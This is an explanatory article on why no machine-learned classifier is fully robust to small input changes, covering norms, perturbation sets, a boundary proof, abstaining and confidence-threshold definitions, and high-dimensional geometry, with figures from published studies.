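# Why no machine-learned model is fully robust, and how to measure and read robustness figures

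## Inputs, decision boundaries and what robustness means

Robustness is a machine-learned model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change in a specified way. Most exact definitions concern classifiers, which are programs that take an input, such as a photograph or an email, and return one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "spam". A classifier learns from examples with known labels. It can score well on new examples of the same kind and still misclassify an image that looks identical, to a person, to one it classifies correctly.

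Two research groups independently found such failures in neural networks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013; online copy 2017) found them while looking for ways to evade malware detectors, and reported them in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace similar tricks against simpler, linear spam filters back to 2004.

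### Regions and boundaries

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a class f(x). The input is a list of numbers, one for each feature. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017) represents each small colour photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The input space is the set of all inputs the model can receive, whether or not they ever occur in use. For CIFAR-10 it has 256^3072 members, a number with 7,399 digits, and nearly all of them look like television static. The classifier still assigns a class to every one, which divides the input space into regions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes.

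With one feature, the boundary can be a single point. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, trained a classifier on five numbers, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. Off-the-shelf software produced a rule that switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The rule classifies all five training points correctly, but 0.4 lies 0.29 from the boundary and 0.7 lies only 0.005 from it.

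With two features, each ranging from 0 to 1, the possible inputs form a square. Each point is a camera's possible measurement of a traffic light, with redness on the horizontal axis and greenness on the vertical axis. A simple classifier answers "red" whenever redness exceeds greenness and "green" otherwise. Its boundary is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, with the red region below and the green region above. Learned boundaries are rarely this straight, and a class may cover several separate regions.

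Many classifiers compute a score and derive the class from it. Biggio and colleagues write a two-class malware detector as a function g. The detector labels an input x "legitimate" if g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise, so the decision boundary is where g crosses zero. In the traffic light example, g is redness minus greenness.

### Distance and perturbation sets

Calling a change small requires a way to measure its size, and the literature mostly uses two measures, called norms. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single number. If an image of three grey pixels changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.7, 0.7), the pixels change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the change has an L2 norm of 0.3 and an L∞ norm of 0.2.

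- L2: √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = √0.09 = 0.3
- L∞: max(0.1, 0.2, 0.2) = 0.2

A limit of 0.25 therefore allows this change under L∞ but not under L2. The gap between the two lengths widens with the number of features. If a CIFAR-10 image has its 3,072 numbers scaled to between 0 and 1, and each changes by 8/255, the L∞ length of the change is 0.031 and the L2 length is about 1.7. Because the lengths can differ this much, a robustness figure is close to meaningless unless the norm is given with it.

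The perturbation set contains the changes that a robustness claim covers. Most often these are all changes of length at most ε (epsilon), so the inputs within reach form a "ball" around x. With two features, the ball is a disc under L2 and a square under L∞. Some applications call for other sets. Biggio and colleagues point out that someone disguising a malicious PDF file can add content but cannot easily remove any. A face recognition system may have to cope with sunglasses, which change some pixels too much to fit within a small per-pixel limit. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) argue that assessing robustness in practice requires stating both the range of changes and the tolerable loss of performance. The tolerable loss is much smaller for a clinical tool than for a spam filter.

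### Local and global robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an input x if no change in the perturbation set alters its prediction. For a ball of size ε:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

If a traffic light has redness 0.7 and greenness 0.3, lowering the redness by 0.2 and raising the greenness by 0.2 brings it to (0.5, 0.5), where the simple classifier outputs "green". An L∞ change of 0.2 is the smallest that produces this output, so the classifier is locally robust at the original input for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.25. At (0.52, 0.48), an L∞ change of 0.02 is enough, so the same classifier is not locally robust there for ε = 0.1. Local robustness therefore depends on the model, the input and the perturbation set.

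Global robustness requires local robustness at every point of input space. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, point out that only a constant classifier can have a minimum margin everywhere, because inputs right next to a decision boundary always have a smaller one. They instead consider the share of realistic inputs with a large enough margin.

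An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong and that lies within the perturbation set of one it gets right. It does not have to come from an attacker; a scratched lens could produce the same pixels. The change does not have to be the smallest that works either. Biggio and Roli call this supposed requirement a misconception, since an attacker with a given allowance has every reason to use all of it to get a confident wrong answer.

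The radius of robustness at an input is the largest distance within which no change makes the model wrong about that input. If the model is already wrong, the radius is zero. For the light (0.7, 0.3), assuming it really is red, the radius is 0.2 under L∞ and 0.28 under L2.

### The model's answer and the right answer

The formula for local robustness compares f(x′) with f(x), the model's own prediction at the starting point, and does not use the true label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines a stricter condition. A classifier is "astute" at an input x with true label y if f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball, which is equivalent to being correct at x and locally robust there.

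A classifier that answers "dog" to every input is locally robust everywhere, for any ε, and even globally robust, but it is useless. This example appears in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that evidence of robustness cannot directly support a claim about reliability unless the evidence refers to the true label.

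Ordinary classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Its prediction stays the same throughout the ball around 60 of those 90 images, and around 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly throughout their perturbation set, is then 60%. A tool that checks only for a constant prediction would report 68%, because it would also count the 8 images that the model misclassifies throughout the ball.

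The radius has two versions for the same reason. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri measure it from the input to the nearest change of prediction, so a misclassified input deep inside the wrong region has a large radius under their definition but a radius of zero under the one above.

### How large ε may be

Astuteness requires the model to predict y throughout the ball, which makes sense only if y is the correct label for every input in it. If ε is so large that the ball around a picture of a 3 contains pictures of a 5, the model has to classify the pictures of a 5 as 3s to meet the definition.

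For each of four standard image collections, Yang and colleagues computed the smallest L∞ distance between two training images with different labels, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and compared it with the ε that researchers typically use. They had to exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from two of the collections.

| Collection | Typical ε | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
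|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, so balls of radius ε around differently labelled images do not overlap. In principle, then, a classifier with perfect robust accuracy on those images exists. One such classifier assigns each input the label of the nearest image. A point within ε of a dog image is more than ε from every cat image, so the rule labels it "dog". The decision boundary runs through the empty space between the classes. This does not show that anyone can train a network to behave this way, and the measurements cover only images that someone had collected.

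They also don't show how people would label the images in between. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to MNIST digits that stay within the permitted distance but alter the true label. In one case, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, less than half the distance between classes in the table, 21% of an automated method's attempts produced an image that a panel of people gave a new label. With a limit of 0.4, editing by hand succeeded in 88% of attempts.

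They then tested a model with proven robustness at ε = 0.4. For 87% of test images, a mathematical proof guarantees that no change within that limit moves the prediction away from the original label. On the hand-edited images, the model's prediction matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the limit was too large, and a model that satisfies it has to ignore differences that people rightly notice.

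A small ε also has a drawback, because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which an L2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same L2 size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognize. An ε small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the harmless noise. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as the classification task. In practice, people choose an ε small enough that the true label should not change, so the resulting robustness claim covers only some of the changes a sensible model should withstand.

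### Worst-case change, random change and shift

Local robustness is a worst-case condition, so it fails if the model's prediction changes at even one point in the ball, however rare such points are. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

Random change is a much weaker test of robustness than a directed search for errors. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a small network that classified handwritten digits. Changes found by optimisation, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, made the network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%.

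Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the prediction stays correct when the input changes at random according to a stated distribution. Dong and colleagues prefer it to the yes-or-no condition for most practical purposes. They argue that every application accepts some risk, and that it is more useful to know what proportion of the changed inputs the model gets wrong than whether it gets any wrong. This argument is persuasive when the changes occur naturally, but much less so when an attacker chooses them, because the attacker will search for a rare input that the model gets wrong and then use it every time.

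A shift of the whole input distribution changes the mix of inputs, and there may be no original image from which to measure a perturbation. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a model trained on traffic signs from a region where it rarely snows and then used on signs in heavy snow. The new photographs may lie far outside every ε-ball around the old ones, so a model with perfect robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 could still misclassify them.

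Reliability concerns how often a system fails in use, so it depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in use. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. In the traffic-light example that Dong and colleagues discuss, reading a green light as red impairs performance, while reading a red light as green endangers people. Both errors may count equally towards a reliability figure, but a safety claim has to address the dangerous one specifically.

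## Why every classifier has inputs where it is not robust

A classifier that gives at least two different answers has a decision boundary, and at that boundary local robustness fails for every ε, however small. The proof doesn't depend on anything about neural networks, training or accuracy, so it also applies to decision trees and hand-written rules.

### The proof along a straight line

Take two inputs a and b that the classifier f puts in different classes. The points on the straight line between them are

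z(t) = a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1.

The prediction is f(a) at the start of the line and something else at the end, so it must switch somewhere. Let t* be the largest number such that the prediction is f(a) at every t below t*. The point z(t*) is the first switching point, and there are two cases:

- The prediction at z(t*) is still f(a). Then a different prediction must occur arbitrarily soon afterwards, because otherwise the first switch would come later.
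- The prediction at z(t*) is already different. Then every earlier point on the line has the prediction f(a), including points arbitrarily close to z(t*).

Either way, every neighbourhood of z(t*) contains inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes. This holds for any norm, because a small enough change in t moves the input by less than any given ε. Local robustness therefore fails at z(t*) for every ε above zero, so global robustness fails too.

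In the traffic light example, let a be the light (0.7, 0.3), which the simple classifier calls "red", and let b be (0.2, 0.6), which it calls "green". The line from a to b is (0.7 − 0.5t, 0.3 + 0.3t). Redness and greenness are equal at t = 0.5, where the light is (0.45, 0.45) and the classifier outputs "green". At t = 0.49, the light is (0.455, 0.447) and the classifier outputs "red", although the L∞ distance between the two points is only 0.005. At t = 0.499, it still outputs "red", and the distance is 0.0005.

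Inputs near the switching point are not robust either. If an input lies less than ε from z(t*), its ε-ball contains a small neighbourhood of z(t*), and so contains inputs of both classes. The non-robust inputs therefore form a band along the boundary. For the traffic light classifier with an L∞ limit of 0.1, the band contains every light whose redness and greenness differ by less than 0.2, which is 36% of the square. With a limit of 0.01, it covers about 4%. The band narrows as ε shrinks, but it exists for every ε above zero.

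### Inputs that come in steps

Digital inputs cannot take every value on a line, so the argument for them is slightly different. Suppose a list of inputs starts at a and ends at b, and each input is at most ε from the one before it. Since a and b have different classes, at least one neighbouring pair in the list must also differ in class. The classifier is not locally robust at either input in that pair.

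Any two images in the CIFAR-10 format are connected in this way. Moving each of the 3,072 numbers in one image towards its value in the other, one level at a time, turns the first image into the second within 255 steps. Each step has an L∞ length of at most 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any classifier that assigns the two images different classes must change its answer at some step, between two images that differ by at most one level in each number. The ε of 8/255 that researchers typically use allows changes eight times as large.

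Izza and Marques-Silva point out that ε must be at least as large as the smallest possible step. If it is smaller, the ball of radius ε around an input contains only that input, so every classifier is trivially robust. For categorical features, where distance is the number of features that change, the smallest useful ε is 1.

The argument guarantees only one such pair, but some rules have far more. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues) considers parity rules, which output 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit changes the output, so no input is locally robust at a distance of 1.

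### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the classifier predicts at least two classes, which excludes only useless constant classifiers. It also assumes that a and b are connected through inputs in scope, either by a continuous path or by a series of steps, each no longer than ε.

If the inputs in scope form separate pieces, with gaps wider than ε between them, a classifier can give one answer throughout each piece and change it only in the gaps. Categorical features create such gaps. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who has a job and refuses everyone else. It is locally robust to any change of income, because changing someone's income doesn't turn "unemployed" into "employed". In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) criticize two earlier verification methods that compare inputs only if their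 categorical features match. They object that a model can pass such a check only if its continuous features never change the class by themselves, so a model with an income threshold would fail.

The gaps must be wider still for a classifier to be robust at every input in a data set, because its prediction must also stay the same throughout the ball of radius ε around each input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a model is locally robust at two inputs and predicts different classes for them, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need two classes at once. Gourdeau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole data set. If the balls around the data overlap to form one connected region, a model can be correct throughout every ball only if all the data have the same true label.

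### A classifier with one feature

Izza and Marques-Silva's one-feature classifier from the previous section, with its boundary at x = 0.69459, shows how a test can miss the boundary.

| Training point | Class | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.6946 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.3054 |

Someone who tests only these five points finds the classifier locally robust at all of them for every ε below 0.0054. With ε = 0.005, all five pass, but the untested input 0.69 fails because it is only 0.0046 from the boundary. At 0.69459, the classifier is not locally robust for any ε.

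Moving the boundary to 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, would greatly improve the test result, since all five points would pass for any ε below 0.15. No classifier that labels them correctly can do better, because 0.4 and 0.7 are only 0.3 apart. This classifier would still have non-robust inputs, now around 0.55. Better training can usefully move this band away from the inputs that matter, but it can't remove the band.

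### Whether certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva draw much stronger conclusions. In the 2023 version of their paper, they call efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile". In the version published in 2025, they say only that such efforts "can be ineffective", but they still claim that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". Their main example is VNN-COMP, an annual competition for software that tries to prove local robustness at inputs sampled from standard data sets. They call any result there that a network is robust "necessarily incorrect".

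The proof does not invalidate local robustness certificates, because a correct certificate at one input remains correct however many other inputs fail. For example, the one-feature classifier is locally robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.005 because it assigns class 1 to every input from 0.695 to 0.705. The failure at 0.69459 is outside that interval, so it does not affect the claim. A VNN-COMP result likewise covers one input, one network and one ε.

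Izza and Marques-Silva also define local robustness at a particular input. The claim that a classifier "declared local robust" is not robust works only if "locally robust" is tacitly redefined as "locally robust at every input", which is global robustness. However, robustness at the tested inputs does not imply robustness of the whole model. Someone who proves robustness at 1,000 test images and then claims "this network is robust for ε = 0.03" has made the mistake that Izza and Marques-Silva describe, and the boundary proof refutes that claim without further testing.

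Part of the dispute is about a definition. Izza and Marques-Silva quote Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who call a classifier certifiably robust if "for any input x" one can easily guarantee a constant prediction "within some set around x". Izza and Marques-Silva read this as requiring the same ε for all inputs, a requirement no useful classifier can meet. But the wording also allows the set to vary with the input. On that reading, the one-feature classifier has a guaranteed radius of nearly 0.2946 at 0.4 and nearly 0.0046 at 0.69, and only the boundary point has no guarantee. That one point means the classifier still doesn't meet the definition if "any" is taken strictly, but the guarantees elsewhere are sound.

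They also searched for failures with Marabou, a program that solves exact questions about neural networks. They gave it two copies of the same network and asked for two inputs within ε of each other that the network classifies differently. For three of the five networks, Marabou found such a pair even at ε = 0.001, taking between 0.1 and 51 seconds. For the other two, both convolutional, it reached the one-hour limit at ε = 0.1 without an answer. The proof already guarantees that such pairs exist for all five networks, so the time-outs show only that the search was hard. The query did not require the inputs to look like a digit or a traffic sign, so the pairs it found are not evidence of failures on realistic images.

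### Perfect classifiers have boundaries too

A classifier can fail to be robust at an input even if it never makes mistakes. Suppose a speed camera flags every car travelling faster than 50 km/h and no others. At exactly 50 km/h it is not locally robust for any ε, because the slightest increase in speed changes its output. That change is correct, and a camera that didn't make it would be less accurate.

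*Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) argues that even an ideal classifier, which labels every possible input correctly, has some inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary, because it still divides the input space into regions. The paper concludes that we should not expect the same radius of robustness at every input. A picture in the middle of the "cat" region should have a large radius, and one that even people find hard to classify should have a small one.

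Robust accuracy requires a model to give the original label throughout the ball, even where the correct label changes. Gourdeau and colleagues note that even the rule that defines the correct labels can therefore fail, and that for parity it fails at every input. They prefer a definition that compares the model's answer at each changed input with the correct answer at that input. A perfect classifier passes this test everywhere, including at its decision boundary.

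The drawback is that someone has to know the correct answer throughout the ball. This is easy for a speed limit, but for photographs it would mean labelling images that nobody has taken. Ordinary data may not contain the necessary information either. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are strings of bits, and the first two bits agree in every string that ever occurs. The true rule might copy the first bit or the second, and no number of examples is enough to tell which. If an attacker flips one of these two bits, the rules disagree, and any model must be wrong according to one of them. So for any model, at least one of the two rules, if it were the true one, would let an attacker cause an error on at least half of the inputs by flipping one bit.

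### Abstaining near the boundary

One way around the proof is to let the classifier decline to answer. Leino and colleagues add an extra output that means "abstain" and redefine global robustness to mean that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different real classes. Along the line from a to b, the answer can now go from "red" to "abstain" to "green", as long as the "abstain" stretch is longer than ε.

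To build such a model, they use an upper limit on how fast each class score can change. Let y_i be the score of class i, let K_i be the most that this score can change per unit of distance, and let j be the class with the highest score. The score for abstaining is

the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all classes i other than j.

In the worst case, the leading class's score falls as much as it can within distance ε while its closest rival's score rises as much as it can. If the leading class still scores higher, no change within that distance can alter the prediction, so the model returns it. Otherwise, the model abstains.

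For the traffic light, let the two scores be redness and greenness. An L∞ change of size ε alters each by at most ε, so both limits are 1. With ε = 0.1, the light (0.7, 0.3) has an abstention score of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. This is below 0.7, so the model classifies the light as red. The light (0.52, 0.48) has an abstention score of 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68. This is above 0.52, so the model abstains. Because it abstains on the whole band described earlier, which covers 36% of the square, any light it classifies as red is more than 0.2 away from any light it classifies as green.

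How much this costs depends on how many real inputs fall in the band. Leino and colleagues trained image classifiers with this method and compared them with ordinary networks, using L2 distances:

| Images | ε | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of their network if it never abstained | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
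| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network is 8.7 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one, and it abstains on a further 18.6% of the images, which it would have classified correctly. The two MNIST rows show how quickly these losses grow with ε. Some of the abstentions are unnecessary because the limits K_i are conservative estimates. Leino and colleagues calculate that tighter limits could raise the CIFAR-10 result from 58% to 64%.

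A classifier that can abstain still has a boundary. If "abstain" counts as an answer, the proof applies to this model too, so there are inputs where a tiny change turns "red" into "abstain". An attacker can no longer use a small change to swap one class for another, but can still use one to force a refusal. This is a clear improvement where a person can take over the difficult cases, but it helps much less in a moving car, which has to do something even when its classifier abstains.

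### Requiring robustness only above a confidence threshold

Athavale and colleagues keep the ordinary classes and weaken the requirement instead. Many networks output a probability for each class, and the highest of these is the network's confidence. Their definition requires a constant prediction only around inputs where the confidence exceeds a threshold κ (kappa):

for all x and x′ within the permitted distance, if confidence(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

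A network can meet this condition and still have a decision boundary, as long as its confidence is low near the boundary. The condition does not guarantee robustness at inputs where confidence is below the threshold.

Requiring robustness only at high confidence has a weakness, because the network also outputs the confidence, which can change without changing any prediction. Suppose the traffic light classifier reports its confidence in "red" as 1/(1 + e^(−s(r − g))), where r is redness, g is greenness and s sets how steeply confidence rises with the difference. The three versions below have the same boundary, so they give the same answer to every input. Each must be robust to L∞ changes of up to 0.1 wherever its confidence is above 0.9.

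| Steepness s | Difference in colour at which confidence reaches 0.9 | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never (the maximum is 0.73) | yes, but it covers no inputs |
| 10 | 0.22 | yes |
| 100 | 0.022 | no |

The first version passes because it is never confident. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call such networks "vacuously safe". They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that making confidence match accuracy is a separate field of research. That is reasonable, but a threshold result is not very informative without the share of inputs above the threshold.

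One of their own results illustrates the problem. They trained a network on 1,000 loan applicants from the German Credit data set to separate good risks from bad ones, with an accuracy of 71%. At confidence thresholds below 0.7, the solver found pairs of nearby inputs with different classes. Above 0.75 it proved that there were none, and they describe the network as globally robust at that confidence "for all input distances". If the distance is unlimited, a single input with confidence above 0.75 would mean that every other input had the same class. The pairs found at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes, so no input can have a confidence above 0.75 and the guarantee applies to no inputs.

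The method is also limited to small networks, with at most 50 neurons in the experiments. It handles only two to five classes because it approximates the confidence, and the maximum error of that approximation grows with the number of classes. The maximum is 0.17 for three classes and would be 0.5 for ten, as in CIFAR-10.

### Restricting the claim to inputs that occur

The remaining fix is to narrow the robustness claim without changing the classifier. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish two ways to do this. One is to use explicit constraints to exclude impossible inputs, such as a loan applicant aged 8 with thirty years of employment. The other is to state the claim relative to a probability distribution over inputs, usually one inferred from the training data.

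They object to the second option because the training data cover a negligible fraction of the input space, so the inferred distribution may be wrong. It may also go out of date, and it makes some inputs unlikely without making them impossible. These are real problems, but accuracy figures have them too, and few people conclude that measuring accuracy is pointless. The objection about unlikely inputs is strongest when an attacker chooses the input.

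They go further and argue that checking robustness on a fixed test set "defeats the purpose of machine learning", because a model is useful only for inputs that nobody has seen before. This would be right if the claim covered only the test inputs, but in practice the test set is a sample, and the share of it that passes estimates the share that would pass among other inputs from the same source. This estimate doesn't establish that the model is robust on every input.

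Restricting the scope to inputs that occur removes non-robust inputs only if those that occur leave a gap around the boundary. Yang and colleagues found such gaps between differently labelled photographs in the image collections they measured. The speed camera's inputs leave no such gap, because cars pass it at 49.99 and 50.01 km/h.

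## How close the boundary lies to ordinary inputs

Every useful classifier has a decision boundary, but the proof of this doesn't show where the boundary lies. In most image classifiers, it passes very close to ordinary photographs. It would do little harm if it passed only through images that look like television static. Some researchers argue that this closeness is unavoidable for inputs with thousands of dimensions. Others reply that real images leave enough room for a robust classifier, and that current training methods fail to find it.

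### Why a small error region can be close to most inputs

On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere covers half of the surface. Adding a strip south of the equator, a tenth of the globe's radius wide, raises the share to 55%. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. On a sphere in 3,072-dimensional space, the hemisphere and the strip leave out at most about one part in seven million of the surface, according to a bound in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). Nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever one draws it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

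*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies an artificial data set whose two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. A rule that separates them at distance 1.15 from the centre classifies all the data correctly, and every data point is 0.15 from its boundary. If a trained network misclassifies 0.1% of the inner sphere in three dimensions, the errors could all sit in a small cap at one pole, more than 1.5 away from half of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, the same error rate puts at least half of the inner sphere within about 0.06 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region, although the other class is 0.3 away.

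So the geometry does not rule out a robust classifier for the spheres, but even a small error rate greatly reduces robustness. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method for building a nearly perfect robust classifier on this data set, and notes that training standard networks to be robust on it is extremely difficult in high dimensions. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits on robustness under the more flexible assumption that a smooth function turns random numbers into images.

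### A theorem and its assumptions

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images. An image made of n numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. The theorem concerns one class, c, and assumes that:

- the images in class c follow a probability density that never exceeds some finite value U;
- the classifier gives a label to every point in the cube;
- it gives the label c to at most half of the cube's volume.

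Draw an image at random from class c. With probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either gets this image wrong or gives a different label after some L2 change of at most ε. The original paper has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) correct in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

The part of the cube with other labels fills at least half of the volume. By concentration of measure, the points within ε of that part fill nearly the whole cube, leaving a remainder of volume at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). An image of class c must lie in this remainder if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε can alter that label. Since the density is at most U, the chance of drawing such an image is at most U times the remainder's volume.

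If class c spreads evenly over the cube, U is 1, and with ε = 1 at least 99.3% of its images are either misclassified or not robust. For CIFAR-10 the cube's diagonal is 55, so a distance of 1 is short. But U grows very quickly as a class becomes more concentrated. If every pixel value in the images of class c stays within one half of its range, U is at least 2^3072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. Even when U is 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, because the formula, which is the same under L∞, gives a lower bound of about −4 on a probability.

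### From an error rate in noise to a distance

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) estimates the distance to the boundary from how often random noise makes a classifier err, which is easier to measure.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at L2 distance d. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The classifier goes wrong when this variable exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore

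d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. Unlike this distance, the total length of the noise, about σ√n, grows with the number of dimensions n.

| Numbers per input | Distance to the boundary | Typical length of the noise | Noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 150,528 (colour photograph, 224 × 224) | 0.23 | 38.8 | 167 |

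A CIFAR-10 classifier can therefore withstand 99% of random changes of length 5.5 and still fail under a chosen change of length 0.23. Reducing the error rate in noise moves the boundary away only slowly. Cutting it from 1% to one in a million about doubles the distance, to 0.48.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The formula was least accurate for a network trained on adversarial examples, where the nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

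The formula can still mislead for a single image. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region, and a search found it at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away.

A related result holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to the noisy images and not to the original. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error reaches this limit when the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues found that the five networks they tested were close to the limit, so errors could not be much farther from typical noisy images in any network with the same error rate in noise.

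### Why random noise misses nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate how rarely random changes find a nearby boundary. They draw changes evenly from a ball of radius δ around an input, with a flat boundary at distance d. The probability that one such change crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − d²/δ²)^(n/2).

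For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million.

They then tested real networks. For each image that an attack could change successfully, they drew 2,000 random changes from balls two, five and ten times as wide as the successful attack, and counted the image if any of them fooled the network. The first three rows below give medians over two-class networks.

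| Test images | Numbers per image | Images open to attack | Of these, fooled by noise at 2× | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

Random noise twice as large as the attack almost never fools the network, even after 2,000 attempts. Noise ten times as large does so far more often than the flat-boundary formula allows. For CIFAR-10, the formula implies that 2,000 attempts should fool the network on at most 0.02% of images, but the measured figure is 40.6%. One reason may be that the attack searched in only one direction for each image, so the boundary could be nearer than the attack suggests. Curvature of the boundary may explain some of the rest. Still,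 someone who tests a network only with modest random noise will find it stable on most of the images that an attacker could exploit.

The two papers disagree about whether training on noise helps, but their findings are compatible, since an error can move farther from an input and still be within an attacker's reach. Sutton and colleagues report that training on noisy CIFAR-10 images barely reduced the share of images open to attack and lowered accuracy a lot. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moved the nearest errors farther away on average, though less than training on adversarial examples did.

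### The gaps between classes

Yang and colleagues measured the distances between training images of different classes and found that, in the standard datasets, the classes are farther apart than the attacker's limit. If they were closer than that, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. The smallest L∞ distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.812 for MNIST, 0.220 for CIFAR-10, 0.110 for SVHN and 0.224 for Restricted ImageNet, in each case at least as large as the smallest distance between training images of different classes. *OCCAM* (2024) also reports gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, under several distance measures.

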